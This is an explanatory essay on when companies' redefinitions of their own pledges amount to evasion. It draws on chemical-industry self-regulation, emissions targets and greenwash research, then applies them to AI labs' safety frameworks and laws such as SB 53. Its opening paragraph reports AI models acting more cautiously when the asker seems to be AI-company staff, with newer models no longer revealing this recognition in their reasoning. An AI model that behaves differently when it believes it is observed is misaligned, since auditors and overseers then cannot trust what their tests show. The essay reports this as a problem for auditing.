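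Insiders also have difficulty testing the models. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave leading models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work for an AI company. The effect was small on average, but it is a reason not to rely only on a company's own staff. An outsider posing as an ordinary customer may see behaviour closer to what the public gets. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so auditors have lost one way of noticing the change in behaviour.

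## When a changed definition is evasion

An auditor can confirm that a company has met its own definition, but she needs other evidence to judge why the company changed it. Five questions help to separate evasion from honest revision:

- Did the harm fall after the change?
- Does the new term track the harm better than the old one did?
- Did the change come just as the old term was about to cost the company something?
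- Did the change only loosen the pledge, or did it also tighten it somewhere?
- Did the company announce the change beforehand and give reasons?

### Why no single test settles a case

Harm can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to a pledge, so nobody can credit the FDA's guidance with the whole fall in antibiotic sales for chickens. It is mostly too early to tell whether AI companies' pledges have reduced harm, because the worst harms they promised to prevent haven't happened.

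A pledge can use a better measure and still set too easy a target. The dye works would improve its measure by counting the copper compound instead of all its waste, but if it already discharges only 10 tonnes of the compound, a promise to stay below 20 requires no cut.

A suspiciously timed change can also be innocent, because people often discover what is wrong with a rule when they first have to apply it. Timing alone therefore can't show whether a company found a flaw in the rule or just realized how much compliance would cost. A company could ease the suspicion by keeping the old rule for the product it is about to launch and applying the new one only to later products.

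The best evidence on loosening and disclosure comes from AI, where *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' safety frameworks. The companies materially changed 306 existing commitments, and they weakened, removed or moved to another document 230 of these, or 75 per cent. They also added 173 commitments, and counting those as changes lowers the share to just under half. A weakening is also not necessarily evasion, since a rule that is too strict can only be corrected by loosening it.

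Companies can loosen a definition but describe the change as something else. Google DeepMind's framework once had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerated research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 pace. The next version replaced this with "historical rates" and gave no number, while the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Companies published some account of what they had changed for eight of the twelve revisions that Zhu traced. From those accounts, a reader could identify 36 per cent of the material changes, learn only roughly which commitments had changed for another 34 per cent, and learn nothing about the remaining 30 per cent. Of the changes that weakened a commitment, 70 per cent were not fully identified, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. Companies evidently often fail to mention changes that do them credit,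 so silence alone is weak evidence of a bad motive.

Zhu draws no conclusion about intent. Zhu was the only human to classify the changes, with language models doing the first pass and the checks. The models agreed with Zhu less closely on whether a company had announced a change than on whether the change was material. The share of changes that accounts failed to identify fully falls from 64 to 49 per cent when changes are counted by section instead of by commitment.

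Several weak signs together can still be informative. Suppose half of all changed definitions are evasions and the signs occur as often as in this table. The figures are invented.

| What outsiders observe | Share of evasions | Share of honest revisions | Chance that it is evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old term was about to bind | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| The change only loosened | 90% | 60% | 60% |
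| The company did not announce it | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| All three | 50% | 12% | 81% |

The last row assumes that the signs are independent, which they probably aren't. A company rushing to launch is likely both to loosen a rule and to skip the announcement, so the three signs together give outsiders weaker evidence than the 81 per cent suggests. Even if that figure were right, about one in five of the companies accused on this basis would be accused wrongly.

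### Two changes at the dye works

Suppose the dye works has promised that its waste water will be colourless. It bleaches the water with chlorine, which costs £400,000 a year and forms compounds that poison fish, though nobody at the company knows about the fish. A week before the next chlorine contract is due to be signed, the finance director decides to save the money. She changes "colourless" to "not strongly coloured" and mentions the change in a footnote about updated standards. Without the chlorine, the river turns faintly pink and the fish come back.

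Suppose a different dye works has promised to limit the copper in its waste water. Its chemists care about the river and argue, sensibly, that what matters is whether fish survive, not how much of one metal the works releases. The company replaces the copper limit with a promise that no fish will die during four days in a tank of its waste water. It publishes the proposal and its reasons six months ahead. It was comfortably within the old limit, and the new test costs more to run. The test covers every poison in the water, but it uses only adult fish, and copper also harms eggs and young fish. After a change of dyes, the copper slowly rises. The fish in the tank survive, but fewer eggs hatch downstream each year.

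| Test | Chlorine dropped to save money | Tank test adopted in good faith |
|---|---|---|
| Did the harm fall? | Yes | No, it rose |
| Does the new term track the harm better? | Yes, since it no longer requires chlorine | No |
| Was the old term about to cost the company something? | Yes | No |
| Did the change only loosen? | Yes | No |
| Did the company announce it beforehand, with reasons? | No | Yes |

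Judging the two cases by harm gives the opposite result from judging them by conduct. By the definitions used here, the finance director's change was not an honest revision, because she made it to save money, but it was not paper compliance either, because the harm fell. The chemists revised their pledge honestly, but the result was paper compliance.

Whether the outcome or the motive matters more depends on the decision. A regulator deciding whether a pledge can replace a law needs to know what happened to the fish, and should prefer the finance director's result. If the question is whether to accept the same company's next promise, the regulator should trust the chemists. The chemists need a biologist to tell them about the eggs, and would probably listen. The finance director needs someone to monitor her, since the next rule she drops may be one that protects the fish.

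Real changes usually have both motives. A scientist may propose a revision because the old test was poor, and a manager may approve it because the new one is cheaper. The question of the company's true motive then has no clear answer. Outsiders can instead check whether the company has also adopted revisions that cost it money, which requires a record of many changes.

### An argument that pledges will be met on paper

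Some critics think that the tests are beside the point, because companies that define their own pledges will nearly always end up complying on paper. Their argument has four premises:

1. A pledge binds a company only through its terms.
2. The company controls the terms.
3. Changing the terms costs less than changing conduct.
4. Outsiders do not notice the change, or do not punish it.

The premises about cost and punishment can be written as an inequality. Let *R* be the cost of redefining the pledge, *p* the chance that outsiders detect what the company has done, *F* the penalty if they do, and *C* the cost of real change. A company that cares only about money will redefine when

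*R* + *pF* < *C*.

Suppose a filter would cost the dye works £4 million. Lawyers and consultants could instead redefine "pollution" for £0.2 million, but customers would cancel £5 million of profitable orders if they found out. With a 10 per cent chance of exposure, redefinition costs £0.7 million on average.

| Situation | *R* (£m) | *p* | *F* (£m) | *R* + *pF* (£m) | *C* (£m) | Cheaper choice |
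|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little scrutiny | 0.2 | 10% | 5 | 0.7 | 4 | Redefine |
| Five times the scrutiny | 0.2 | 50% | 5 | 2.7 | 4 | Redefine |
| Ten times the penalty | 0.2 | 10% | 50 | 5.2 | 4 | Buy the filter |
| A much cheaper filter | 0.2 | 10% | 5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Buy the filter |

With a £5 million penalty, the chance of exposure would have to exceed 76 per cent before the filter became the cheaper choice, but with a £50 million penalty it would only have to exceed 7.6 per cent. Making real change cheaper also helps, which critics of voluntary pledges tend to forget.

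The argument is valid for a company that behaves like this, but its premises are empirical, and researchers have tested something close to each one.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

A pledge might bind a company through more than its wording, because managers who sign one may come to believe in it, learn from other signatories or fear embarrassment in front of them. Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association launched in 1989, is a good test of this. The industry's reputation had collapsed after accidents such as the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands. Every member had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices.

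The codes did not say how much pollution a member had to cut. King and Lenox (2000) observed in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled a company for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

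King and Lenox studied the toxic emissions that 3,606 American plants reported by law from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the programme. Members improved no faster than other companies, and on some estimates more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying that the programme did harm, though more confident that it had not helped.

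Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over those years. A member could therefore have cited its own cleaner plants as proof that the programme worked, and only the comparison with non-members shows otherwise.

Two later studies by the same pair of economists found that membership had opposite effects on pollution and accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants, while pollution across the sample was falling by 4 per cent a year. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent.

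The accident figure depends heavily on method. Companies choose whether to join, so the researchers based their estimate on regulatory pressure over pollution, which was meant to push companies into the programme without affecting accidents directly. Such pressure might also make managers more careful about safety, in which case the estimate is too high. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Still, both methods found a reduction, and this is the best evidence in the literature that a pledge without penalties can change conduct.

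Accidents and pollution may differ because of who they harm. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while steady emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Accidents at one chemical company had also been damaging others, and Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this spillover grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank once the industry had set up its own regulatory body. A pledge seems more likely to work where the companies themselves suffer from the harm.

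### Who else can hold the terms

A company does not always control the terms of its pledge alone. After 2005, Responsible Care required members to obtain third-party certification, which should have made it harder to comply only on paper. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents.

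These results don't refute the experiment in Gujarat, because the auditors there measured emissions against a legal limit that the regulator could enforce. Chemical companies only had to be certified under a programme that their own industry had designed. Outside verification seems to achieve little if the industry still sets the terms.

American nuclear power shows that more outside control can help. Utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and the political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful. King and Lenox attribute this partly to the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so other industries may find this hard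 to copy.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes that effective programmes need pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and usually impartial checks. He adds that good programmes need ways to make new rules as they grow, so a pledge that never changes is not ideal. King thought his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care achieve its promise, but the studies of certification give little support for that.

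### Companies that do change their conduct

Real change is sometimes cheap, and some managers want it for its own sake. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. About 61 per cent met their targets, and they reported larger cuts than the companies that failed. Some of the cuts may have come from cheap electricity certificates, but a critic who expects nearly universal evasion would have to show that most of them did.

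Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants that were subject to clean-air regulation and had committed to police their own compliance. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. The inequality predicts this, because inspection raises the chance of detection.

The inequality does not predict their other result, that plants were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. A company that pledges under threat may mainly want the threat to go away. If so, motive affects the outcome after all, and a regulator who gets a promise by threatening a rule may get one that is less likely to be kept than a regulator who inspects often.

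Short and Toffel also found that plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. They concluded that self-regulation can draw on an organisation's sense of obligation but can't replace enforcement. This is awkward for voluntary pledges, because the companies with the worst records most need to change their conduct.

### Companies that outsiders watch

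Campaigners sometimes punish misleading claims, and *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) models what happens when they do. The paper defines greenwash as reporting good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad, so that its image is better than its record. In the model, an activist audits companies and penalises those that report a success while hiding a failure.

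A simplified version shows how companies respond. Suppose a company has had one success and one failure. Full customer confidence in either activity is worth £1 million to the company. Customers start out 20 per cent confident in each activity if the company has a bad reputation, and 90 per cent confident if it has a good one. An audit has a 30 per cent chance of finding greenwash, which carries a £1 million penalty.

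| What the company reports | Bad reputation (£m) | Good reputation (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Only the success, with no audits | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Only the success, with audits | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| The success and the failure | +0.6 | −0.8 |

Both companies greenwash when there are no audits. Audits make full reporting the best choice for the company with the bad reputation and silence the best choice for the one with the good reputation. In this version, customers draw no conclusions from silence. In Lyon and Maxwell's full model they do, but the result is the same. More pressure deters greenwash, makes poor performers report more, and stops some good performers from reporting at all.

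For pledges, this suggests that harshly punishing broken promises would reduce evasion but might also reduce the number of promises made. There is some evidence that companies tailor what they say to their audience. *Brownwashing*, from University of Michigan News, describes research by Lyon in which some companies understated their environmental progress, while growing companies and those seeking regulatory approval for new projects were more likely to exaggerate it.

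Evidence from actual targets suggests that outsiders usually don't watch whether companies meet them. Of the 1,041 companies that Jiang and colleagues followed, 88 missed their targets, and the media covered only three of these failures. The researchers found that missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings, although announcing the targets had improved both media sentiment and ratings. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that the media were more likely to report an outcome if the company had disclosed it.

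This supports the premise that nobody punishes companies for missing targets, but it weakens the conclusion, because if missing a target openly has no consequences, a company has little reason to pay lawyers to redefine it. Another 320 of the 1,041 companies' targets disappeared, nearly four times as many as failed. Where nobody is watching, a company may find it easiest to collect the praise for a pledge and then stop mentioning it. Paper compliance is more likely where somebody will ask about the result but won't look closely at the answer, as when a programme requires a report. Lyon and Maxwell cite American electric utilities that reported reductions in their greenhouse gases to a voluntary government programme between 1995 and 2003. The programme let them report only successful projects, and their total emissions rose while those of utilities outside the programme fell.

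### How far the record applies to AI

AI companies fit the premise about control better than most. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that the leading labs define safety, judge whether they have met their own standards, interpret the results and revise their commitments unilaterally. It acknowledges that several have delayed or restricted a model because of their own tests, but finds that, as of April 2026, no institution could compel them to do so.

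King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's pledge against independent data because federal law required plants to report their emissions. They thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Nobody keeps a comparable inventory of the danger from AI models. Accidents are a poor substitute because, as King and Lenox note of chemical plants, they are too rare to reveal much about one company's performance. An AI company could go years without a disaster despite weak safeguards, or have one through bad luck despite good safeguards.

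The comparison with older industries is unfair to AI companies in other ways. The science of testing models is young, so their first rules were bound to contain mistakes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) accept in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that some companies may have weakened commitments because they learned that the originals were badly calibrated. They add that a company may tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public text. Early mistakes explain why the terms change so often, but they explain less well why changes to existing commitments mostly weaken them, unless the companies began by promising too much. That is possible, but outsiders cannot confirm it without the reasons for each change, which Stelling and colleagues found were often missing.

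AI companies also publish their revisions, whereas the tobacco companies kept what they knew about compensation to themselves. Zhu could count the weakenings only because old versions of the frameworks survive, many on the companies' own websites. Anthropic has issued marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven main revisions, though not for the largest. Microsoft's account left 86 per cent of its material changes unidentified or only partly identified, and xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Journalists and campaigners are quick to pick up changes at Anthropic and OpenAI, so those changes are probably far more likely to be detected than the disappearance of companies' climate targets was. Other developers get much less attention.

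The third difference is legal. California's SB 53 binds large developers to their own frameworks and requires them to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice must say how and why a framework changed and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

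California has begun to use its investigative powers. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) reports that the state served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September over the Hugging Face breach, and that it is monitoring the industry's compliance more broadly. But SB 53 did not cover the breach itself, and the state senator Scott Wiener called this gap a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made that request in August, though it had once opposed the law. A company that wanted only the freedom to redefine its promises would not obviously do that, but OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing accident and may also have wanted the same rules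 for its competitors.

The inequality suggests that fines alone won't do much. Suppose honouring a safeguard would delay a model and cost its developer $200 million, while reinterpreting the rule would cost $1 million. Suppose also that regulators have an even chance of proving a breach and imposing a $5 million fine. Reinterpretation then costs $3.5 million on average, or $6 million if regulators are certain to succeed. With an even chance of proof, the penalty would have to exceed about $400 million to make compliance cheaper. Lost customers, departing staff or a lawsuit from investors might cost that much.

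A company that amends its framework first has only to publish a justification, and Zhu found no sign that this duty had made revisions clearer. Companies' accounts failed to fully identify 60 per cent of material changes before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and 67 per cent afterwards. The difference may be due to chance, since there were only three revisions before that date and five after. Zhu proposes that the law require a list of every changed commitment, stating whether each has become stronger or weaker. The list would not reveal motives, but it would show which commitments had been loosened and make the question about disclosure much easier to answer. The AI Office could draw up the list itself, since it already receives both versions of each signatory's framework.
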